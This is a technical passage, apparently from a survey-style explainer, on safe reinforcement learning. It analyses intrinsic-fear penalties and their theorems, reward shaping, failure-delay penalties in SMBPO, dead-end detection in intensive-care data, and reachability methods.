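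In the tests by Mani and colleagues, all agents failed less but earned less reward when the safety requirement was stricter. For the same number of failures, though, the agents that received the prediction generally earned more. The researchers did not test intrinsic fear, so the experiments don't show whether its penalty or the prediction works better on the same task. A designer who is confident in the distance assumption has a reason to use the penalty, while one who doubts it can start with the prediction.

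### How much failure does learning require?

Both methods learn from past failures. Even the best agent in the table of pen results dropped the pen more than 4,600 times during training. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) treats this need to fail first as a fundamental obstacle to safe exploration.

A few failures can be enough to identify a bad action. Suppose an action causes a failure 10% of the time if it is unsafe and 1% of the time if it is acceptable. Each failure multiplies the odds that the action is unsafe by ten, and each success lowers them by about 9%. If the action is unsafe, it takes about 32 trials on average, including about three failures, to move from even odds to 100 to 1.

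In *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) build on a test of this kind. Their learner repeatedly chooses among several slot machines, some of them unsafe, and discards any that look unsafe. They prove that it finds all the unsafe machines within a finite expected number of rounds. If the learner discards machines on weaker evidence, it finishes sooner but loses more safe ones. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) extends the approach to environments with many states, where harm may appear some steps after the action that caused it. In these environments, the time needed to detect an unsafe action trades off against the learner's exposure to unsafe events.

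An agent doesn't have to learn about every unsafe action in a large environment. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, consider an agent that must follow a fixed policy as closely as safety permits. Suppose the policy is to steer a car 10 degrees to the right, but any angle above 4 degrees leads to a crash. The closest safe choice is 4 degrees, which differs from the intended angle by 6. The car therefore has to learn that angles between 4 and 16 degrees are unsafe, because it would otherwise choose one of them over 4. It never needs to learn that 30 degrees is unsafe, because 4 is closer to 10.

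Massiani and colleagues call these tempting but fatal actions the *critical set*. They prove that a rule which permits the best safe action in each state produces the right behaviour if and only if it excludes the whole critical set. It can wrongly permit every other unsafe action. The agent can learn such a rule without special exploration. It can follow its policy when the current rule allows it and otherwise take the nearest permitted action, which leads it to exactly the mistakes it needs to learn about.

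In a test on a simulated hovercraft with one state variable and one control, the agent started with a cautious rule and learned for 20 episodes of at most ten steps each. It failed four times in 196 steps, the last time in episode 15. The final rule excluded 43% of the safe combinations of state and action, but the agent's actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2% of the control range on average. When the policy chose actions at random, every action that led to failure was in the critical set, and the agent had to learn the whole boundary.

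By this argument, a fear model that covers only the dangers the agent has met isn't always defective. If the agent has never tried to approach the lower edge of the hill, its fear model doesn't need to cover that edge. But a reinforcement learner keeps changing its policy, and the critical set changes with it. Massiani and colleagues leave open how many more failures this requires. The fear model may lack examples just when a new policy leads the agent to a new kind of danger.

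Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, do allow the policy to change. Their learner knows no safe policy in advance, only that one exists, and it has to keep the average cost of each action below a threshold. It may exceed the threshold while it learns. Over K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the total excess is at most of the order of

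H√(SAK) + S²AH²,

up to logarithmic factors. Once K is large, 100 times as many episodes can bring about ten times as much total excess, so the average per episode falls to a tenth. If every unsafe action exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed amount, the total grows far more slowly still.

Zuo and colleagues also prove that any learner must sacrifice some reward to rule out unsafe actions, and that the amount depends on how hard those actions are to recognise. An action is hard to recognise if its cost is barely above the threshold, or if it only rarely leads to a state with no safe way to continue. An action that leads to such a state once in 1,000 tries looks harmless in most samples of a few hundred. These results are for environments small enough for the learner to keep a separate record for every state, so they don't cover a neural network that generalises between states and can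 forget.

### Recognising danger in new environments

If an agent has to fail to learn which states are dangerous, the designer can let it fail in a simulator or in another task. This helps only if what it learns carries over. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents on a limited number of small grids, each with one lava cell and one goal, and tested them on new grids. Even after a DQN had trained on 1,000 grids and performed perfectly on them, it walked into the lava on some new ones.

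A classifier that blocked actions it judged catastrophic reduced these failures, and so did averaging the estimates of nine separately trained DQNs. With more than 100 training grids, however, the agent with the classifier reached the goal less often than the plain DQN, probably because the classifier was too cautious.

The results were worse in CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent has to jump over lava. Combining five agents did not significantly reduce the number of falls. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because more time passes between the mistake and the fall. On the grid, the agent touches the lava one step after the wrong move, but in CoinRun it falls in several steps after a bad jump and can't change course in the air.

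They then tested whether the agents' own value estimates could predict a fall. A fall within the next step was much easier to predict than one within the next ten. Disagreement among the five agents improved the one-step predictions when the agents had trained on only ten levels, but it helped less with a longer window or more levels. This makes the radius hard to choose. The agent needs a warning before it enters an irrecoverable state, so long delays call for a large radius, but the classifier is less reliable in new environments when it has to predict further ahead.

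Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, moved a trained safety network to a new task while the agent was still learning. This "instinct" network takes the state and the agent's proposed action, and outputs a replacement action and a weight m between 0 and 1. The agent carries out m times its own action plus (1 − m) times the replacement. The instinct network first learned in a task where collisions with hazard zones were acceptable. Its reward was higher when m was close to 1, which discouraged it from interfering unnecessarily.

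In a new task with buttons to press, a randomly initialised agent guarded by the instinct network spent a median of 608 of about 64.5 million training steps in hazard zones, or roughly one in 106,000. Agents without the network, including one that had practised avoiding hazards in the earlier task, had far more collisions. The guarded agent moved more slowly and earned slightly less. The experiment also assumed that hazards look the same to the sensors in every task, which makes it an easy test of generalisation. The instinct network had to go through many failures in the earlier task before it could prevent most of them in the new one.

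More recent work tests failure detectors on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (2025) finds that the internal activity of these models contains signs of success and failure that are similar across tasks. Its detector learns from successful and failed attempts at some tasks and predicts failure in tasks it has not seen, so that the robot can stop, backtrack or ask for help in time. On those unseen tasks, it balanced accuracy and speed better than earlier detectors. Most of these failures would be ordinary unsuccessful attempts rather than catastrophes, so designers can collect many examples without much harm.

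Even for such failures, a single warning sign may not be enough. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals and tests them on real robots and in simulation. One works well when an unfamiliar situation makes the robot move in rapid jerks. The other is better at detecting a robot that keeps repeating a failed action or falls back on a default movement unrelated to its surroundings. Each signal did well on some tasks, but only the combination was reliable across them.

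## Working out what a penalty on dangerous states costs

A fear penalty changes what the agent maximises, so the best policy under the penalty may not be best under the original reward. Lipton and colleagues prove two theorems about this difference, one bounding the reward lost when the fear model is perfect (Theorem 1) and one for a fear model learned from data (Theorem 2).

### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 measures a policy π by its average return J(π), the long-run average reward per step. If the agent discounts future rewards, J(π) is the expected discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts it on the same scale. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so J(π) does too. Let v(π) be the share of time that π spends in the danger zone, so that v(π∗) is the visit rate ε. A perfect fear model outputs 1 in the zone and 0 elsewhere, so a policy's average return with the penalty is

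J(π) − λ · v(π).

Let π̃ be the policy for which this is highest. Theorem 1 states that

J(π̃) ≥ J(π∗) − λε.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Under the penalty, the original optimum π∗ earns J(π∗) − λε. The distance assumption enters here and nowhere else, as the claim that ε is small.
2. No policy does better under the penalty than π̃, so π̃ earns at least J(π∗) − λε with the penalty included.
3. Taking the penalty away can only raise the return of π̃, so J(π̃) is at least J(π∗) − λε as well.

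The inequality holds even if the distance assumption is false, but ε is then large and the inequality is too weak to be useful.

With discounting, early visits to the danger zone count for more. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 spends its first five steps crossing a dangerous bridge and then earns 1 per step forever, while an agent that stays behind earns nothing. The discounted visit rate is 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049, and crossing gives an average return of 0.951. If λ is just above 19.4, the penalty outweighs this return and the best policy is to stay behind. The agent then loses 0.951, which is also λε, so the bound can't be tightened without further assumptions. Without discounting, a single crossing would not affect the agent's long-run average visit rate, so no finite penalty would stop the agent from crossing.

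### The penalised optimum visits the zone no more often

The second step of the proof also limits how often π̃ enters the danger zone. Rearranging it gives

λ · (ε − v(π̃)) ≥ J(π∗) − J(π̃).

The right-hand side can't be negative, because π∗ has the highest original return. So for any positive λ, v(π̃) is at most ε. If the fear model is exact, the penalised optimum therefore spends no more time in the danger zone than the original optimum. This conclusion doesn't need the distance assumption, but it does need ε to be the exact visit rate of π∗, not just an upper limit on it.

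A policy can spend less time in the danger zone and still cause more catastrophes. Suppose one policy spends 10% of its time in the zone and has a catastrophe on one in 10,000 of those steps, while another spends 1% of its time there and has a catastrophe on one in 100. The second policy spends a tenth as much time in the zone but causes ten times as many catastrophes. A penalty for each step in the zone favours crossing it quickly, even if a quick crossing is more likely to end in catastrophe than a slow one.

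Both results also compare policies that are already optimal, so they don't cover the falls and collisions that happen during learning. If a learner gets within α of the best penalised return, the same proof shows that it loses at most λε + α, but α is usually impossible to measure for a deep network. A DQN that forgets may never converge to an optimum. Theorem 1 limits the harm a penalty can do, while the evidence that a penalty helps comes from the experiments.

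### How the method can work when the bound is empty

Lipton and colleagues used a fear factor of 0.5 on the Atari games. If ε were 0.01, Theorem 1 would limit the loss to 0.005 per step. Whether this is small depends on the agent's average reward. An agent that scores one point every 200 steps averages 0.005 per step, so it could lose all of its reward within the bound.

In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40. No policy can lose more than 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound, λε, gives no information once ε reaches 0.025. The earlier estimate put an optimal player in the danger zone 20% to 80% of the time, which makes λε between 8 and 32, yet every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling.

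These facts are compatible, because an upper bound above 1 doesn't imply a large loss. The proof of Theorem 1 compares π̃ with the original optimum, but the same steps work with any other policy π:

J(π̃) ≥ J(π) − λ · v(π).

A cautious policy can give a much better bound than π∗. By the same rough calculation as before, a player who hovers at a height of 0.90 in Adventure Seeker spends about 0.02% of the time above 0.95, so a fear factor of 40 reduces its reward by less than 0.01 per step. It earns about 0.89 per step after the penalty, so the optimal average with the penalty must be at least that high. The optimal average without the penalty is about 0.96, so the penalty lowers it by at most around 7%.

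This gives a separate guarantee under the weaker claim from the 2017 version of the paper. If some good policy π never enters the danger zone, v(π) is zero and the penalised optimum does at least as well as π, however large λ is. For the robot barber, the penalised optimum loses almost no reward if a slightly longer shave is almost as good.

The proof also works if we replace ε with the fear model's average output along π∗, which can be much lower because the learned penalty shrinks where the player hovers safely. But with λ = 40, this average would have to be below 0.025 for the bound to be informative.

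These arguments explain only why the penalty need not reduce reward much. The agents stopped falling because the penalty reached the network in time to correct its estimates.

### Choosing the fear factor

Theorem 1 favours a small fear factor. If a designer can accept a loss of 0.05 and believes that ε is 0.01, λ can be at most 5. But a small penalty may leave the agent in the danger zone. Suppose that the best policy which never enters the zone earns g less than π∗. Comparing π̃ with that policy gives

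v(π̃) ≤ g / λ.

If g is 0.05, a fear factor of 40 keeps the penalised optimum out of the zone at least 99.8% of the time, while a fear factor of 0.5 guarantees only 90%. The designer therefore needs some idea of how much reward is lost by avoiding the zone, as well as how often an optimal policy visits it.

A very large fear factor can make catastrophe the better choice for an agent that is already in danger. The intrinsic fear pseudocode subtracts λ for each step into a danger state and λ when the episode ends. Suppose a player in Adventure Seeker is at 0.995, λ is 40, γ is 0.99, and the fear model outputs 1 everywhere above 0.95. Ignoring noise, the player can fall off in one move, for a penalty of 40. To get to safety, it has to enter four more danger states, for a discounted penalty of about 158, and the rewards it can collect on the way and afterwards are worth about 95. Falling therefore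 gives the higher return, as it does for any λ above about 32.

This problem affects only players close to the edge. A player who starts in the middle and turns back at 0.95 rarely gets that close, which may be why Lipton and colleagues' agents still learned to stay on the hill. A designer can check for the problem by comparing what a player loses by ending an episode with the total penalty it would receive on the way out of the zone.

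Another option is to penalise only the failure itself. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that, under its assumptions, if the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, any policy that is optimal with the penalty is also the best of those that avoid failure. This requires no assumption about how far optimal behaviour stays from a catastrophe. But the threshold can be extremely large if the agent is short-sighted relative to the time failure takes to arrive. The theorem also covers only optimal policies, so it doesn't solve the problem of forgetting.

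### Theorem 2 and errors in the fear model

A real fear model makes mistakes. Theorem 2 compares an agent that uses a learned fear model F̂ with one that uses the perfect model F, and judges both by the return with the perfect penalty. If both agents use the same discount factor, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model costs at most a constant multiple of

λ · (d + ln(1/δ)) / N.

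N is the number of training samples, and d is the *VC dimension* of the set of classifiers from which the designer chooses F̂. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that those classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, a classifier for Adventure Seeker could mark every height outside some interval as dangerous. Such classifiers can label any two heights in all four ways, but they can't label three increasing heights safe, dangerous and safe, so their VC dimension is 2.

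Why small errors lead to small losses can be shown with a simpler argument than the published proof. Let e(π) be the average difference between F and F̂ along policy π, and let π̂ be the best policy under the learned penalty. Swapping one fear model for the other changes the penalised return of π by at most λ · e(π). We can apply this once to π̃, the best policy under the perfect penalty, and once to π̂. As π̂ is at least as good as π̃ under the learned penalty, its loss under the perfect one is at most

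λ · (e(π̃) + e(π̂)).

The theorem also covers an agent that plans with a smaller discount factor than the true one, and adds a term for the resulting short-sightedness. The proof of that part assumes rewards between 0 and 1, although the penalty can lower them to −λ. This mismatch doesn't matter when the two discount factors are equal, because the extra term disappears.

The published proof limits the fear model's average error to 3,200 · (d + ln(1/δ)) / N. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and δ = 0.05, N has to reach about 3.2 million before this limit drops below 1, and until then it gives no information because an average error can't exceed 1. Limiting the error to 1% takes about 320 million samples. Even the interval classifier for Adventure Seeker, which has a VC dimension of 2, needs 16,000 samples before the bound drops below 1. Yet the actual agents stopped falling within 14 runs, when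 their fear models had been trained on only about 70 examples of danger, at five danger states per fall. The theorem shows that errors shrink as data accumulates, but it can't explain why so little data was enough.

### Where the samples come from

Theorem 2 relies on samples from the states that the agent's own policy visits, which can leave an important error undiscovered. Suppose room A gives a reward of 1 per step, room B gives 0.5, and both are safe. The learned fear model wrongly marks room A as dangerous, and λ is 1. The agent then expects a net reward of 0 from room A and stays in room B, where the fear model is always right. The measured error stays at zero however many samples the agent collects there, and it keeps losing 0.5 per step. In the inequality above, e(π̂) is 0 but e(π̃) is 1. A guarantee therefore also requires samples from the states that an agent with a perfect fear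 model would visit.

The policy also changes during training. Lipton and colleagues address this in an appendix, where they add a term for the difference between the states that successive policies visit. If the policy changes slowly, the term is small. But when a DQN in Adventure Seeker switches from hovering to running over the edge, it visits very different states, so the term is large just when the agent most needs a reliable fear model. The term doesn't help in the two-room example either, because the agent has settled in room B and the states it visits no longer change.

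In practice, the program trains the fear model on equal numbers of states from the danger and safe buffers, rather than on states in the proportions the policy visits them. This is a minor problem by itself, because if each buffer otherwise matched the policy's visits, no state would be more than twice as common in the visits as in the training data, and the error could at most double. A bigger problem is that the buffers contain states from many earlier policies. The learning bound also requires independent samples, and successive states are not independent.

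### Whether the learning bound applies

The fear model in Theorem 2 is a classifier that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Choosing a classifier this way is called *empirical risk minimisation*. For its error rate, Lipton and colleagues cite a result from Hanneke's *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015). PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees hold with high probability and allow a small error. Hanneke's result is for a different method, which trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote.

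The difference matters because a single classifier doesn't always achieve the majority vote's rate. Hanneke's bound for the majority vote is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ)) / N, while the standard bound for empirical risk minimisation multiplies d by a logarithm that grows with N. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) state in *Majority-of-Three* that no single classifier chosen by empirical risk minimisation can attain the optimal expected error in general. As written, Theorem 2 therefore gives a rate that its training method may not achieve.

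One repair is to use a majority vote for the fear model. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) prove in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that three classifiers are enough, each trained on a separate third of the data. But the constant in their bound is 10 million, so with a VC dimension of 1,000, the bound drops below 1 only after about 10 billion samples.

The other repair is to keep the single classifier and accept the logarithm, which gives much better numbers. The standard bound, which Hanneke uses as a lemma, limits the error to

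(2/N) · (d · log₂(2eN/d) + log₂(2/δ)),

where e ≈ 2.718. With d at 1,000 and δ at 0.05, this drops below 1 at about 12,100 samples and reaches 1% at about 2.8 million. Hanneke's own bound has a constant of 1,800, and it would become the smaller of the two only after more than 10²⁷⁰ samples. So for a designer, replacing the cited bound with the older one makes Theorem 2 both easier to justify and far less demanding.

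All of these bounds assume that some classifier in the chosen set labels every state correctly. The fear model's labels often rule this out, because the same state can lead to a catastrophe in one episode and not in another. In Cart-Pole, Lipton and colleagues chose a wider radius so that some states would appear in both buffers. Without that assumption, according to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as much data instead of about ten times. The guarantee is also weaker, because it only compares the fear model with the best classifier in the set, which may make many mistakes.

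### Changing the reward without changing the optimum

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a way to add rewards that never changes which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the extra reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode that ends in state s_N after N steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel out, and the discounted extra rewards add up to

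γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. If episodes never end and the potentials are bounded, discounting removes the first term instead. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the method preserves the order of all policies by return, not only the best one.

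Without the subtraction, extra rewards can cause strange behaviour. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on Ng and colleagues' paper, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 per step and earns an extra 3 for each step towards a goal. It can go in circles and gain 1 for every two steps, forever. With potentials, it loses the extra 3 on each step back, so circling no longer produces a net gain.

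Ng and colleagues also prove that any other added reward, apart from one that only rescales the existing rewards, may change the optimum unless the designer assumes more about the environment. The fear penalty −λF(s′) isn't potential-based, because the agent doesn't recover the penalty when it leaves the danger zone. Unlike potential-based shaping, intrinsic fear therefore needs an assumption such as the distance assumption.

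A designer could penalise danger with a potential Φ of −40 in the danger zone and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.99, the agent loses 39.6 when it enters the zone, gains 0.4 for each step it stays inside, and gains 40 when it leaves. This is consistent with the theorem. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a cycle can have positive extra rewards even though the total doesn't favour any policy.

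An agent also gets the penalty back when a catastrophe ends the episode. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the final state must have a potential of zero, or the optimum can change. In his example, one final state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The extra rewards make the agent prefer the worse state whenever γ is above about 0.1. But if the potential at the bottom of a cliff is zero, an agent that falls from the danger zone gets its 40 back on the last step. If the designer leaves the potential there at −40 to prevent this, it acts as an ordinary penalty for the catastrophe, and the guarantee no longer holds.

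Some designers deliberately give up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers tasks in which the agent earns a reward only at the goal. If every final state has a potential of zero, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, so an agent that nearly reached the goal scores no better than one that made no progress. The paper's method keeps non-zero potentials at the end of an episode because faster learning may be worth a change in the optimal policy.

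Potential-based shaping can help an agent learn faster, especially if the potentials are close to the optimal state values, but it can't make the final policy more cautious. In the cliff walk without slips, the shortest path stays optimal whatever potentials the designer chooses, while a fear penalty above 0.2 moves the agent one row away from the edge. If a mistake in the original reward makes stepping off the cliff optimal, it stays optimal under shaping.

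## Planning with a known limit on how long failure takes

A fear penalty can reduce reward because it applies in states from which the agent could still stay safe. Thomas and colleagues penalise only the catastrophe states themselves. Instead of the distance assumption, they assume that once a catastrophe becomes unavoidable, it happens within a known, fixed number of steps, the failure delay H\*. An agent that can predict a little further ahead than that can foresee the catastrophe before it takes the action that makes it unavoidable.

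### A limit set by the brakes

In their example of a car that can no longer stop for a pedestrian, the collision happens before the car would have stopped. H\* is therefore at most the stopping time, which was 25 steps for the car described earlier.

An engineer can measure a stopping time on an empty test track. The measurement doesn't depend on the reward and, unlike the distance assumption, requires no knowledge of what an optimal driver would do.

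Either assumption can hold without the other. A robot barber that shaves at the edge of injury violates the distance assumption, but if the blade can stop within one step, H\* is at most 1. In the cliff walk without slips, an agent beside the cliff can always step away, so no state is irrecoverable, even though the shortest path runs along the edge. Conversely, an optimal policy may never go near a one-way track that leads to a cliff after 200 steps. The distance assumption then holds, but H\* is about 200.

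The designer still has to set the limit carefully. On a wet road where the car can brake only half as hard, H\* doubles to 50 steps. H\* also has to cover every labelled catastrophe, so the slowest one determines its value. If the designer counts running out of fuel in a desert as a catastrophe, H\* has to cover a delay of hours.

### How large the penalty has to be

Thomas and colleagues alter the task so that an agent entering a catastrophe state stays there forever and receives −C at every step. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and the environment is deterministic. Suppose an agent in a safe state can choose between an action that keeps it safe and one that makes a catastrophe unavoidable.

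1. After the unsafe action, the agent earns at most r_max per step for H\* steps and then −C forever. Its return is at most (r_max(1 − γ^H\*) − Cγ^H\*) / (1 − γ).
2. After the safe action, it can avoid catastrophe forever and earn at least r_min per step, for a return of at least r_min / (1 − γ).
3. The safe action is certain to be better if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Rearranging gives

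C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H\* − r_max.

The table gives the smallest C for rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99.

| H\* | Least C per step | Discounted total, from the moment of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 |

The values of C look small for short delays because the agent receives the penalty C at every step after the failure. A program that ends the episode at a catastrophe has to subtract the total penalty, C / (1 − γ), at once. If it subtracted only 0.11 for H\* = 10, an agent could collect a reward of about 9.6 on the way to the catastrophe and lose almost none of it.

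The proof also contains an off-by-one error. It allows H\* steps between the last safe state and the catastrophe, but in the assumption the count starts one step later, at the irrecoverable state. Using H\* + 1 in the formula corrects the error and raises the first value in the table from 0.106 to 0.117.

An agent that never fails never receives this penalty, so the best policy with the penalty is also the best of all policies that avoid catastrophe, however close to catastrophe it operates. This result does not depend on the visit rate ε, unlike the bound on the return lost to a fear penalty.

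*Safe Value Functions* derives a threshold for a penalty that the agent receives only once. With the same rewards and discount factor, its formula gives about 13, 177 and 15,300 for the three delays, close to the totals in the table. The paper also assumes a uniform limit on the time to failure, but notes that many standard models of physical systems violate this assumption. In a smooth model, a state just outside the safe region may drift towards failure arbitrarily slowly.

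For example, suppose a robot can push just hard enough to hold a ball at one point on a slope. If the ball starts slightly below that point, it rolls away, and its distance from the point grows by 10% per step. It takes 73 steps to get a metre away if it starts one millimetre away, and 145 if it starts a thousandth of a millimetre away. No finite H\* covers every starting position. The paper treats this as a fault of the models, which can be accurate enough to control a system and still predict failure times that don't match observation.

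### Learning from imagined falls

An agent needs to know how its environment behaves to find the best policy under the penalty, so Thomas and colleagues have it learn a model and practise in that model. Their theory uses a cautious model, which predicts a set of possible next states. If the set always contains the true next state and the agent plans for the worst member, its value estimates never exceed the true values. An unsafe action is worth less than r_min / (1 − γ), so any action whose pessimistic estimate reaches that level must be safe. In unfamiliar states the set has to be large, so every estimate may fall below that level, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

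The practical algorithm is Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). It repeats these steps:

1. The agent collects an episode with its current policy. Before the first one, it acts at random to provide initial data.
2. The program trains an ensemble of neural networks on all the data so far. Each network predicts the next state and reward, along with its uncertainty.
3. The program recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards observed.
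4. Starting from states the agent has really visited, the program simulates H further steps under the current policy, picking one of the networks at random for each step.
5. The agent learns from a mixture of 10% real and 90% imagined steps. Every catastrophe state has the value −C / (1 − γ).

An imagined fall does no damage, so the agent can learn from failures it has not had. However, the program must detect whether an imagined state is a catastrophe. This requires more than the detector of Lipton and colleagues, because a car's impact sensor can't register a collision that happens only in a model.

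Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a running cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The cheetah failed if its head touched the ground, and the others if they fell over. Each robot earned reward for moving forward. The researchers removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the reward would not already encode safety. They used H = 10, which worked slightly better than 5, and ran each algorithm with five random seeds.

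They compared SMBPO with the same algorithm at C = 0, with a version that restored the upright bonus, and with four model-free methods. One model-free method switches to a separate recovery policy when it predicts danger, one rejects risky actions, and the other two add a weighted penalty for risk. SMBPO performed at least as well as the model-free methods, with a fraction of their violations. With C = 0, the agent learned about as quickly but failed more often. When they set C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning. They plot violations as curves without giving totals, but SMBPO reduced falls without eliminating them.

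The proof doesn't guarantee zero falls for this program, because the program departs from the proof in several ways. It averages over the networks instead of using the worst case, because the pessimistic version was too cautious and explored poorly. It estimates the range of rewards from data, and its policy keeps some randomness to help exploration. No one checks that H exceeds H\*, either. A step of the standard hopper lasts 0.008 seconds, so ten steps cover 0.08 seconds, and a robot that has lost its balance may take longer than that to fall. In that case, a C calculated for ten steps may be too small.

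*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) keeps the failure-delay assumption and the formula for C but does not use a learned model. The agent trains a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the discounted probability of failure, and the program reduces positive rewards in proportion to that estimate. In seven simulated robot tasks, the agent had considerably fewer violations than six other methods, with similar or higher returns. But the program also reduces rewards in states that are merely risky, so the agent may again give up useful behaviour near a catastrophe.

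### When outcomes are random

If outcomes are random, perhaps no action is completely safe. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline an extension that accepts a small risk p. An action is *p-irrecoverable* if the probability of an eventual catastrophe is at least p even when the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. They assume that any such action leads to a catastrophe within H steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does next. With rewards from 0 to 1, the first condition on the penalty becomes

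C > (1 − qγ^H) / (qγ^H − p).

The argument works only if qγ^H is greater than p. The proof has to assume that the acceptable action's small risk of catastrophe is immediate and that the unacceptable action's catastrophe comes as late as possible. If discounting reduces the weight of the late catastrophe too much, increasing C penalizes the acceptable action more than the unacceptable one.

With q = 0.5, p = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed about 1.4 for H = 10, 6.1 for H = 100 and 55 for H = 200. No penalty satisfies the condition once H reaches 230. At H = 300, for example, qγ^H is about 0.025, but the proof requires it to be greater than p, which is 0.05.

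Thomas and colleagues also remark that q can't be larger than p, but this holds only if some action's minimum risk is at or just above p. If every action's minimum risk is either below 1% or above 90%, for example, p can be 0.05 and q can be 0.5. The extension applies only when qγ^H exceeds p, which is impossible unless q is larger than p, so it requires a clear gap between acceptable and unacceptable actions. Thomas and colleagues left experiments with random environments for later work.

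A penalty also makes it hard to allow a chosen amount of risk. *Safe Value Functions* gives an example in which the best permitted policy takes a risky but rewarding action 10% of the time. With a penalty, the best policy always takes the action if the penalty is below a certain value and never takes it if the penalty is above that value. At exactly that value, every mixture has the same return, so maximising return does not favour 10% over any other rate.

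### Dead-ends in exploration and in intensive care

Another line of work doesn't need a value for H\*. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) studied environments full of dead-ends, their term for irrecoverable states. A dead-end is certain to lead to a bad outcome in a finite number of steps, which may be random. If the only rewards are far from the start, an agent that explores at random keeps falling into dead-ends and may take impractically long to learn, which they call the bridge effect.

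Their remedy limits how often the agent may choose a dangerous action. If the action leads to a dead-end or an immediate bad outcome with probability at least x, the agent may choose it with probability at most 1 − x. To apply this rule without a list of dead-ends, the agent learns a second set of values Q_D, from a reward of −1 for a bad outcome and 0 for everything else, without discounting. At the optimum, −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of a bad outcome after action a. The limit is then

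π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

An action that makes failure certain has a value of −1, so the agent is never allowed to choose it. An action with an 80% risk of failure is still allowed one time in five, which leaves a 16% chance of failure at that step. The rule can be added to any exploration method, and it has been tested with a random walk on tasks including Montezuma's Revenge.

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* applies the idea to hospital records, where nobody can experiment with harmful treatments. The data cover 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps and the treatments into 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One network estimated the lowest achievable risk of death, and another estimated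 the highest achievable chance of recovery. Because deaths were rare, every training sample of 64 steps included two that ended in death, which resembles the balanced sampling in intrinsic fear.

The networks raised a red flag when the estimated risk of death passed 25% and the estimated chance of recovery fell below 75%. Among patients not used in training, they flagged over 12% of the treatments that non-survivors received 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. They also flagged 2.7% of non-survivors as being in a dead-end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. About a third of non-survivors stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

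A flagged patient was not necessarily beyond help. The networks raise a flag at a value of −0.25, whereas a true dead-end has a value of −1. Whether a state is a dead-end also depends on the best available treatment, but the researchers used the median value across all 25 treatments because estimates for rarely used ones were unreliable. A patient with a few good options left could therefore be flagged. The researchers warn against reading the flags as exact dead-ends or using them to deny anyone treatment. They had not tested the method at a second hospital.

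The estimated values fell four to eight hours before the first flag, while doctors were sharply increasing fluids and vasopressors. The treatments they gave scored well below the five rated safest, and the researchers suggest that treatment choices may have contributed to the decline. But doctors may also have given more aggressive treatment because they saw the patients getting worse, and records alone can't easily separate the two explanations.

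### Reachability

Control engineers have a way to calculate which states are irrecoverable, called *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. As *CrossSafe* (2026) sets it out, the designer chooses a margin h(s) that is negative exactly in the catastrophe states. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts to keep that margin as large as possible. It satisfies

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

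If V(s) is negative, no policy can avoid catastrophe.

In the earlier icy corridor, let the margin be the position minus 0.5, so that it is negative only at position 0, the catastrophe. From the icy positions 1 and 2, the agent always slides to 0, so V is −0.5. From position 3, it can step back and forth between 3 and 4, so V is 2.5. If the ice were 500 positions long, V would still be −0.5 everywhere on it. The calculation doesn't sum over time or depend on how long the catastrophe takes, so it doesn't need H\*.

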